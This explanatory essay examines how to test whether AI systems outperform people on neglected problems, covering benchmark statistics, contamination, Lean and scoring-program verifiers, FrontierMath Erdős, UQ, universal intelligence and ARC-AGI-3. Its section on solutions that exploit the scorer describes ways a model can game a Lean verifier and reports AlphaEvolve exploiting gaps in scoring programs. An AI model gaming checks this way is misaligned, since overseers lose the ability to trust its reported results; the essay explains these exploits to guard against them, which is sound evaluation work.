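On difficult unstudied problems, both people and AI may fail almost every time. If a solver's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it solves none of *n* independent problems is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system that solves none of 50 problems could therefore have a true success rate as high as about 6%. By the same rule, a system that solves all 50 could still fail on about 6% of such problems.

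A system with a true success rate of 1% has a 61% chance of solving none of 50 problems, so most tests of that size would give it the same score as a system that could never solve any. Success rates this low are realistic, since Aletheia's was 0.7% on the Erdős problems. To rule out a success rate above 1%, testers would need to see the system fail on all of about 300 problems.

Measuring an AI's lead over human experts takes more problems than measuring its success rate alone. Suppose the AI can solve 4% of some group of problems and the experts can solve 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each side would have to attempt about 420 problems. If an expert needed a week for each, that would take about eight years of expert time. Testing the attention claim would take even more problems, because it compares the lead on neglected problems with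 the lead on well-studied ones. If many of the problems come from one author or one field, a single new idea might solve several of them, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated problems.

Graded scores can reduce the number of problems needed. If the task is to design a delivery route, testers can record the length of each route, which is useful even when nobody finds the best one. But the scale has to extend beyond the best human result. Manheim thinks self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, but because they have to obey the speed limit, nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

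### Using a problem uses it up

People start studying a problem as soon as they use it in a test. Experts work on it to provide human scores, developers examine their models' failures, and solutions may end up in later models' training data. OpenAI found that all three models it probed for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce wording or code from some of the tasks. One task required a setting called "edit_only", which its description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 inferred that it should add the setting because it recalled that a later version of the software had one.

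Wohnig and colleagues propose keeping questions secret until the test, replacing some of them in each round and never reusing a question once it is public. Testers would also publish a hash of the questions and answers in advance, so others could later confirm that nobody had changed them. Such secrecy can be hard to maintain when an AI company pays for the test. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions and had access to all their solutions except 50 that Epoch AI held back.

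Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't stop developers from training a model on the same type of question. If they know that next year's test will use newly invented card games, they can train the model on thousands of other invented card games. Each game in the test would still be new, but the model would have had a lot of practice at learning new card games.

Replacing the questions also makes scores harder to compare from year to year, because a higher score may only mean the new questions were easier. Exam boards can adjust for difficulty because they know how earlier candidates did on similar questions, but nobody has that information for an unstudied problem. A safer approach would be to give the same new problems to people, current models and a few older models at the same time.

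### Questions that nobody can answer

One proposed test can be graded without knowing the answers to its problems. *The Impossible Test* (Noever and McKee, 2024) put 675 questions from Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and similar sources into multiple-choice form and counted "I don't know" as the only correct answer. The best models gave that answer 62% to 68% of the time. GPT-4 gave it on 35.8% of the questions rated harder but only 20% of those rated easier.

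The test is an imperfect measure of whether a model admits ignorance. One question concerns Legendre's conjecture, which states that there is always a prime number between two consecutive square numbers. The wrong options include that all square numbers are even and that 24 is prime. A model could reject these and choose "I don't know" by elimination, without identifying the conjecture as unsolved.

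The test also cannot show whether an AI has solved problems that humans haven't. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 100%, while a system that had proved Legendre's conjecture would lose the mark for that question if it gave any other answer. The test's answers also go out of date as people and AI solve the problems. Noever and McKee acknowledge that a question about quantum behaviour could have seemed unanswerable in the 1920s. Most of their questions have also been studied but not solved, since a problem usually has to attract some attention before it appears on a list.

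It is still worth measuring how often an AI admits it doesn't know the answer, along with how often it succeeds. Most of the answers Aletheia proposed for the Erdős problems were wrong, and on a problem nobody has studied, an expert could need days to check each wrong answer.

### What a workable test needs

- **A fair choice of problems.** Testers choose them by a rule fixed in advance, measure prior attention before anyone starts, and include well-studied problems of similar complexity.
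- **Scoring that does not depend on a human answer.** A verifier, a later outcome or a contest between systems could take the place of the answer key.
- **Room above the best human result.** The scale must be able to distinguish a small lead from a large one.
- **A human comparison on the same problems.** Capable people attempt them afresh, with stated time, tools and money.
- **Enough information to detect a difference.** This means hundreds of problems or graded scores, with every failure published.
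- **New problems for each round.** They stay secret until everyone has finished, and nobody uses them as unstudied problems again.

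## Can an answer be checked when nobody knows it in advance?

A test needs no answer key if it has a verifier, a procedure that checks a proposed answer without comparing it to a known one. Verifiers are useful because many problems are far harder to solve than to check. For example, a Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For decades nobody could find one with 668 rows, and the number of ways to fill a grid of that size has more than 100,000 digits. But a computer can check any proposed grid within seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

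There are three main kinds of verifier:

- A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It can handle general statements, but someone has to write both the statement and the proof in that language.
- A testing program checks whether an object has the required properties, as with the Hadamard matrix. If a proposed object fails, that does not show that no such object exists.
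- A scoring program measures how good an answer is, such as how many circles of a given size it fits into a square. It can rank answers even if nobody knows the best possible score.

### A worked example

Erdős called the first problem on Bloom's website "perhaps my first serious problem". It dates from 1931, when he was 18. The goal is to choose *n* positive whole numbers so that no two different selections from them have the same sum, while keeping the largest number, *N*, as small as possible.

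With four numbers, the powers of two (1, 2, 4 and 8) work, so *N* can be 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 is better because it lowers *N* to 7. A program checks this set by adding up all 16 selections, including the empty one, and gets 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 21. No sum appears twice, so the set passes.

A natural score is *N* divided by 2ⁿ, where lower is better.

| Set | *n* | *N* | Score |
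|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.500 |
| 3, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 7 | 0.438 |
| 6, 9, 11, 12, 13 | 5 | 13 | 0.406 |
| 20, 31, 37, 40, 42, 43, 44 | 7 | 44 | 0.344 |
| Bohman's construction, the record until 2026 | Large | | 0.220 |

A good score carries over to larger sets. For example, doubling every number in 3, 5, 6, 7 and including 1 as a fifth number gives 1, 6, 10, 12, 14, which also has no repeated sums and the same score of 0.438. So a single set scoring below 0.220 would also beat the record for every larger *n*.

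A counting argument limits how low the score can go. The 2ⁿ selections must have different sums, and no sum can exceed *n* × *N*, so *N* must be at least (2ⁿ − 1)/*n*. Erdős and Leo Moser later proved a stronger limit, but it still allowed scores to fall towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the score always stays above some fixed positive number.

GPT-6 Astra disproved this in 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that it proved that sets exist with scores arbitrarily close to zero. The proof does not establish how large those sets have to be, so the testers had no particular set to run through a program. Even with a set to test, listing the sums soon becomes impossible as the set grows, because each added number doubles the number of sums, and a set of 100 numbers has more than 10³⁰. The testers needed a proof assistant to check this result.

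The choice of verifier also affects who gets credit. A solver that improves the record from 0.220 to 0.210 would get credit from a scoring program, but not from a test that requires a proof or disproof of the conjecture.

### FrontierMath Erdős

In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, a model must prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. The conjectures cover 65 of the numbered problems on Bloom's website. The model has no human help or internet access, but it has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

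Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also solved Erdős's first problem during that run, but the solution did not count because it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices. The testers had metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's.

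Two solutions against none is a small difference, and two successes in 68 attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 0.4% and 10%. The testers made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, which give a better idea of how reliable it was.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
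| #126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved conjectures #74 and #126 on every attempt, for less than $300 each time, so it would probably have solved both in almost any benchmark run. The other four models solved neither, so Astra's higher score is probably not due to luck. But Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none.

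By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 open problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's results page. Epoch AI can drop any solved problems that later models may have seen in training, but the remaining problems will be harder on average, so scores from different years will not be comparable.

It is also unclear how to use such results to compare AI with people. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) calls the best AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. That is plausible for famous problems on which many experts had failed. But nobody has given these 68 conjectures to a fresh group of mathematicians with the same budget as the AI, and $300 would pay an expert for only a few hours.

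### Testing programs and scoring programs

FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, has 50 problems, each with its own testing program. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that each model gets four runs per problem and can output up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) in each run. A solution that the program accepts counts towards the headline score only after a mathematician confirms it.

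Checking answers with a program still requires a lot of judgment. According to the benchmark's change log, Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. It later removed another because it was no longer confident that the object existed in a size the program could check. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI estimates 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable in the required form. A system that solved every solvable problem might therefore score only 60%, and nobody would know that it had solved all it could.

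The first problem that an AI solved in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Open Problems benchmark is no longer part of it. Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath Open Problems* quotes Epoch AI's announcement that an AI had settled the problem, a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it and failed. Epoch AI had listed the problem as moderately interesting, but in July it decided that the problem had not been notable enough to include. That decision may well be right, but if testers reconsider a problem's importance mainly after an AI has solved it, they will tend to discount the AI's successes.

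Testers also have to decide who solved a problem, because a verifier checks only the answer. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked the 668-row Hadamard matrix as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude. A day earlier it had credited humans with solving a problem in group theory, although one of its solvers said that drawing a sharp line between the human and AI contributions would be "practically impossible". Epoch AI has since added a "human + AI" category, which is more accurate but makes it harder to measure how far one leads the other.

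Scoring programs avoid part of this difficulty because they can reward partial progress. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes programs that produce candidate solutions, a scoring program ranks the results, and the model revises the best programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried the system on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several.

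Two benchmarks in computer science also use tasks whose best possible score is unknown. ALE-Bench, which the Japanese company Sakana AI helped to create in 2025, takes 40 tasks from programming contests on problems such as routing and scheduling. FrontierCS had 156 open-ended tasks at its launch in December 2025. The ALE-Bench tasks are especially useful for measuring an AI's lead over people, because hundreds of people attempted each one under the same rules when it was new. Their scores can show where an AI would have ranked, and a higher score than the winner's may still be possible.

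### Unsolved questions without a reliable verifier

There is no reliable way to check answers to most questions outside mathematics and programming. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The topics range from number theory to identifying a science-fiction book from a half-remembered plot.

The questions came from a pool of about 3 million that were unanswered. Of these, 33,916 were at least two years old and had enough views and votes. AI models then removed questions that seemed vague, subjective or too easy, which left 7,685, and human reviewers helped choose the final 500.

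Nobody had an answer key, so Nie and colleagues used AI models as "validators" to screen the proposed answers. The validators check each answer for errors several times, and the screening can require a unanimous verdict. They tested this approach on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for which they had answers. As models improved, their ability to judge answers rose faster than their ability to produce them.

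The best model in the 2025 paper passed the validators on 15% of the UQ questions, or about 75 of them. Human reviewers confirmed that some of these answers were correct, but the 15% is not a success rate, because when correct answers are rare, most of the answers that pass even a fairly good validator can be wrong. In an invented example, only 10 of the model's 500 answers are right, and the validators pass 9 of those 10 and 66 of the 490 wrong ones. The model would pass on 15% of the questions, but only 12% of the answers that passed would be right.

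UQ may still contain more unstudied problems than the mathematical benchmarks. Nie and colleagues chose questions that had attracted attention, but views and votes measure how many people were interested, not how much they worked on an answer. Two thousand people may have read a question about an obscure novel without any of them spending an hour on it. Asking readers how long they had spent trying to answer each question would help separate neglected questions from difficult ones.

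Human experts can judge answers more carefully, but this takes much more work, and they would have to repeat it for every new AI system. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, which used ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty referees reviewed 39 AI submissions, and at least one submission received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

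### When a valid proof answers a different question

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what people intended. Erdős problem #741 concerns the density of a set, and "density" has several technical meanings. An AI agent disproved one reading of the problem and proved another, while a third remains open. Whether the agent solved the problem depends on which reading Erdős had in mind.

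Epoch AI used AI to write 18 of the 68 formal statements for FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI warned that errors might remain and began looking for more expert reviewers. The same concern applies to the 372 results in OpenAI's October release. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note that 42% of these results came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

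A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of an incorrect proof of the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it instead produced a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted the new proof, but this was no evidence that the user's argument was valid.

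Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so establishes a weaker result. They do not claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does describe a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

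This matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, but less to a benchmark that scores only the Lean proof, where people need to check only the statement, which is usually short. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in every case. But their result covers all possible texts, so it does not prevent an expert from checking a particular one-line conjecture.

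Unstudied problems cause more difficulty for proof assistants. Lean's large library of definitions and theorems covers only what people have already formalised. A problem in a new area may need new definitions, which people may get wrong, and the AI may also have to prove background results that the library lacks. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result missing from the library. If libraries cover less of the mathematics needed in neglected areas, a test that requires Lean proofs will understate the AI's lead there.

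### Solutions that exploit the scorer

An AI can sometimes satisfy a verifier without solving the problem. In Lean, a model could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, assume the conjecture as an axiom, or insert the word "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. FrontierMath Erdős guards against this with a program called Comparator, which requires the proof to use the original statement and definitions, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof in isolation.

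Other verifiers can be easier to fool. If a scoring program checks only certain points to confirm that a curve stays above zero, a solver can submit a curve that dips below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited such gaps.

Some of the 101 problems in HorizonMath ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians have calculated only approximately. The verifier accepts a formula if its value matches the known digits, and an AI judge rejects answers that just copy the digits. A formula can still match by coincidence. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but it differs from one by less than a trillionth. A match to hundreds of digits would be much stronger evidence, but it would not prove that the formula is correct.

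### Computing power instead of insight

A system may also solve a problem by trying vast numbers of possibilities. Such a solution is weaker evidence that AI has better ideas than people, but the method does not matter if the test is meant to show who performs better with given resources.

Testing at a fixed budget helps, but it does not show how much more an AI could do with more money. The benchmark run with Astra cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions. Across all attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 and got five solutions. A better test would measure how the results of both AI systems and people change across several budgets.

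The cost of each result should also include failed attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in its October release took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. But the company posed about 4,000 problems to get 372 results. If the failed attempts used as much computing power as the successful ones, each result cost about 11 times that estimate.

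Repeated attempts at a problem can give some evidence about insight. Astra's six disproofs of #74 seem to contain three distinct arguments, and so do its four proofs of #126. This suggests that Astra did not depend on one lucky idea, although Adamczewski and Bloom call their comparison of the proofs superficial.

### Generating fresh problems

People have already studied most listed open problems, and using them as tests could also harm mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) describes an open letter from 28 Fields Medal winners that more than 8,000 other mathematicians have since signed. The signatories warn that using open problems as a benchmark could end lines of inquiry early, without producing new techniques or understanding.

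Testers can avoid both difficulties by generating problems at random. One example is finding Lyapunov functions, which show that a system is stable. Like the energy of a pendulum with friction, such a function always falls as the system moves, so the system must eventually settle. For a system in which *x* shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, *x*² is a Lyapunov function because it falls whenever *x* is not zero.

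According to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, a model from Meta found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of randomly generated systems in 2024, while earlier algorithms had managed 2.1%. Nobody had worked on those systems, but mathematicians had studied the general problem for a century, and the model was compared with other algorithms, not with people. The failures are hard to interpret because some of the systems may have had no Lyapunov function.

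Researchers could test the attention claim by comparing a familiar task with a new variant. In the original version of Erdős's first problem, a person can look up the best known set of seven numbers, so an AI has little chance of taking a lead. The researchers could then add a rule that no selection of the numbers may add up to a perfect square. The program can check the new rule almost as easily, the search is about as large, and the scoring is the same, but there is no record to look up. If the attention claim is right, the AI's lead over people should be larger on the variant.

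This would still be a modest test, because much of what people know about the original problem helps with the variant. People could reuse less of that knowledge if the rules were stranger, but it would then be harder to show that the two tasks are equally complex. A small version might need only a routine computer search, which would mostly test programming.

Fresh problems also matter less. Mathematicians wanted the answer to #74 before it was solved, but almost nobody would care about the smallest set that avoids perfect squares. Experts might not try very hard on such problems, which would exaggerate the AI's lead, so the testers would need to pay them or offer prizes. Even then, a large lead on invented puzzles might not carry over to neglected questions in medicine or engineering.

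### An exam written by the AI

12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI*, a blog post from February 2026, suggests reversing the usual roles. Instead of answering questions from people, an AI would write an exam for them, called "AI's First Exam". The post argues that an AI is obviously a superintelligence if its exam meets three conditions:

- Human experts cannot answer the questions, even with existing tools, including other AI systems.
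- People can verify the answers and easily understand them once they see them.
- The AI has a correct answer key.

An AI could exploit a loophole in these conditions by multiplying two enormous primes and asking people to recover them from the product. People would fail, though they could check the answer at once, and the AI would know it only because it had chosen the primes. The post's author therefore added a fourth condition, that the AI must be able to solve its own exam without the key. A reader similarly suggested giving the exam to a different AI or a new copy of the same one.

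When the author tried the idea on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, both wrote puzzles that relied on hidden information. Gemini asked people to guess a 20-word sentence from its initials, its Scrabble score and the sum of the computer codes for its characters. Its answer key also gave that sum as 14,048 instead of 14,016, because Gemini had counted the capital M at the start as lowercase. Claude gave a list of words and claimed that they followed a secret rule, then noticed that the first word broke it.

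The fourth condition removes such tricks, but an exam that meets all four would still show less than the post claims. In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra could have set Erdős problem #74 as an exam question. Experts had failed to solve it, Lean could check the answer, and Astra solved it in all six attempts. But Astra failed on most of the other conjectures, so a single question shows only that an AI is better than people at something.

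Requiring answers that people can easily understand would also exclude results such as an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the exam could leave out the problems on which an AI is furthest ahead of humans.

The main weakness for the attention claim is that the AI chooses the questions. It could pick the subject that suits it best, and a large lead there would not show whether it led because humans had neglected that subject. Testers could instead assign it pairs of subjects, one heavily studied and one neglected, and ask for the same number of questions in each. They would then give the questions to experts for a fixed time and to a new copy of the AI without the key, and compare how often each succeeded.

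## Can a test use an invented world that nobody has studied?

Testers who cannot find a suitable neglected subject can invent one. They could write a game with new rules, or a simulation in which gravity follows a different law, and give it to people and AI systems on the same day. Neither group could look up a solution, and the testers would collect human scores from scratch. Because the testers wrote the rules, they might also be able to calculate the best possible score, which they can rarely do for a real problem.

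Suppose a player must cross a grid in as few moves as possible and discover what each colour of square does. A program tries every route and finds that the shortest takes 14 moves. If the best person takes 30 moves and an AI takes 20, the AI's lead is 10 moves and the headroom is 16. The real headroom is a little smaller, because newcomers must use some moves to learn what the colours do and could finish in 14 only by luck.

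People and the AI would still not start out exactly equal. People have evolved good eyesight and a sense of how objects behave, while the AI may have trained on thousands of similar games. The world can be new but of a familiar type, like a freshly generated logic puzzle.

### Every world a computer could run

The most ambitious version of this idea uses all possible worlds. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

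In one example, a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results in all environments into one number, its universal intelligence:

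Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has high complexity.
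- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard choosing 10 as a sign of intelligence, so they give simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

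To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A general agent earns rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in them, so its total is 0.9/8 + 0.8/32 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.138. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere gets about 0.001. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score for this reason. If the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless until people reprogrammed it.

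These weights are poorly suited to testing the complexity claim. An environment that is ten bits more complex counts about a thousandth as much, so an AI that beat people only in complex environments would have almost no lead in the total score. To test the claim, researchers should report the AI's lead over people separately at each level of complexity.

Testers would also need to measure difficulty, because a complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine a complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does, so no agent could outperform another there.

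Nobody can compute universal intelligence exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no procedure can find the Kolmogorov complexity of all of them. An environment's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. To prove that a program is the shortest, someone would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those would still be running, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell whether they will ever produce the right output.

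### Drawing worlds at random

Testers can estimate the score by sampling. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generate random bits until they have a complete program, then use that program as the environment. The chance of producing any particular program halves with each extra bit of length, so short programs come up more often, and the testers do not have to calculate any complexities. An agent's score is its average reward over many such environments.

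Legg and Veness wrote their environments in a slightly modified form of Brainfuck, whose eight symbols make random programs easy to generate. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn, though about 90% finished within that limit. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. To compare two agents, they gave both the same sample of environments, which reduced the risk that one would win by getting easier worlds.

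This kind of test needs neither a human reference nor an answer key, and it is very unlikely that anyone has studied the worlds it produces. But the results depend on the programming language used to generate those worlds. Legg and Veness point out that a list-based language would produce more worlds that reward skill with lists, and a logic-based one would produce more logical puzzles. They expect the choice of language to matter for all but the most powerful agents.

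The format could also exaggerate an AI's lead over people. A person who receives a stream of meaningless numbers cannot use eyesight or intuitions about physical objects, and may get bored. The AI might then win by a wide margin even in random worlds that are not complex.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The designers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, instead built their worlds around human abilities. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and the rules. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

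The games use no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. They rely on what the designers call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, that some shapes are symmetrical and that some things pursue goals. The designers also tried to make the games different from existing video games and from each other. They treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This rule is a practical use of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, since two problems with a short joint solution have a lot in common.

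To set the human standard, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

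An AI's score on a level is the square of the baseline divided by its own number of actions, up to a cap. For a level with a baseline of 20 actions, the scores would be:

| Actions the AI takes | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 20 | 100% |
| 17 | 115% (the cap) |
| 2 | 115% (the cap) |

Testers stop the AI once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions. Later levels count for more, with the sixth counting six times as much as the first. The score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%, even if the AI beats the baseline on every level.

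The foundation counts actions because it regards intelligence as learning efficiently, following Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it. Thinking does not count as an action, so an AI can reason at length before each move without losing points, although this costs money.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

Scores rose rapidly after the March 2026 release. The figures in the table come from the foundation, The Decoder and the newsletter writer Alberto.

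| Model | Score in the official set-up | Score with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called the 7.8% score both scandalously good and scandalously bad, because it was far above every earlier model's score and far below people's. He expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, and it did by September if the last column counts.

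The two columns differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the official set-up, now called the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI tested it with two settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the record grew too long. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

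Chollet accepted settings of this kind as fair if the developer offered them to all customers and had not made them for the benchmark. ARC Prize then added a second set-up, the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features each developer designed for its model. This seems closer to the human test, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. At its lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with these features and 35.2% in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

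The format of the games may have lowered the early scores too. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces a set of text games with hidden rules, also rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps needed. The text versions could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, the result suggests some of the gap in March came from difficulty reading a grid and remembering earlier moves, rather than from an inability to learn new rules.

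Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the later improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, so the company could have trained it this way. There is no direct evidence that it did, but Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional Witness puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

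The foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, in which numbers stood for colours. During one test, Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number although nobody had told it the code. The foundation tries to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by keeping 110 of the games private and making them different from the 25 public ones.

### Whether these scores can show a lead

ARC-AGI-3 was a good test of whether AI could catch up with ordinary people, but it is much less suitable for measuring how far ahead an AI is. This is partly because the foundation excluded or revised any game that fewer than two people could finish, and a capable AI might have its largest lead on those games.

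The foundation tried 414 candidate games on people and kept 135, so the rejected games may already offer a better test. The foundation would first have to remove those with bugs or unfair rules, which probably caused some of the rejections. It could then give the rest to Astra. If Astra finished many that people could not, that would be evidence of a lead that the official score cannot show.

The requirement that two people succeed also means that "100% solvable by humans" is not a typical person's score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people made 342 attempts at the public games and finished every level in 145 of them, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 people finished the game with the lowest success rate. Alberto's claim that people reliably score above 90% therefore looks too high. The forum user momom2 estimated a human average of 40% to 80%, which is more plausible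 because players get partial credit for an unfinished game.

The cap hides much of any lead on the games that remain. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Finishing a level in half the baseline number of actions would score 400% without the cap, but it scores 115%, and the whole game scores at most 100%. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation accordingly described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity", even though it needed only about half as many actions as the baseline.

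An agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reached the cap on 62% of the public levels it completed, so its score could not show how much better it was on those levels. The cap is sensible because a player who found a two-action shortcut in one level could otherwise distort the average. But the foundation could instead report the median ratio of AI actions to human actions, which a few extreme results would barely affect.

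The baseline for the 51.7% figure is the median player who finished the level, so even that figure doesn't show a lead over the best humans. The foundation originally used the second-best player, but changed the baseline after noticing that an unlucky early choice in at least one level could rule out the shortest solution, which meant the best human results partly reflected luck. The new baseline is fairer for judging whether an AI has reached ordinary human ability, but it also makes a lead over humans easier to claim.

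For each level, the foundation's data include the fewest actions any newcomer took and an estimate of the fewest possible for someone who already knows the rules. Comparing Astra's action counts with these two figures would show roughly how far it is ahead of the best newcomer and how much it could still improve.

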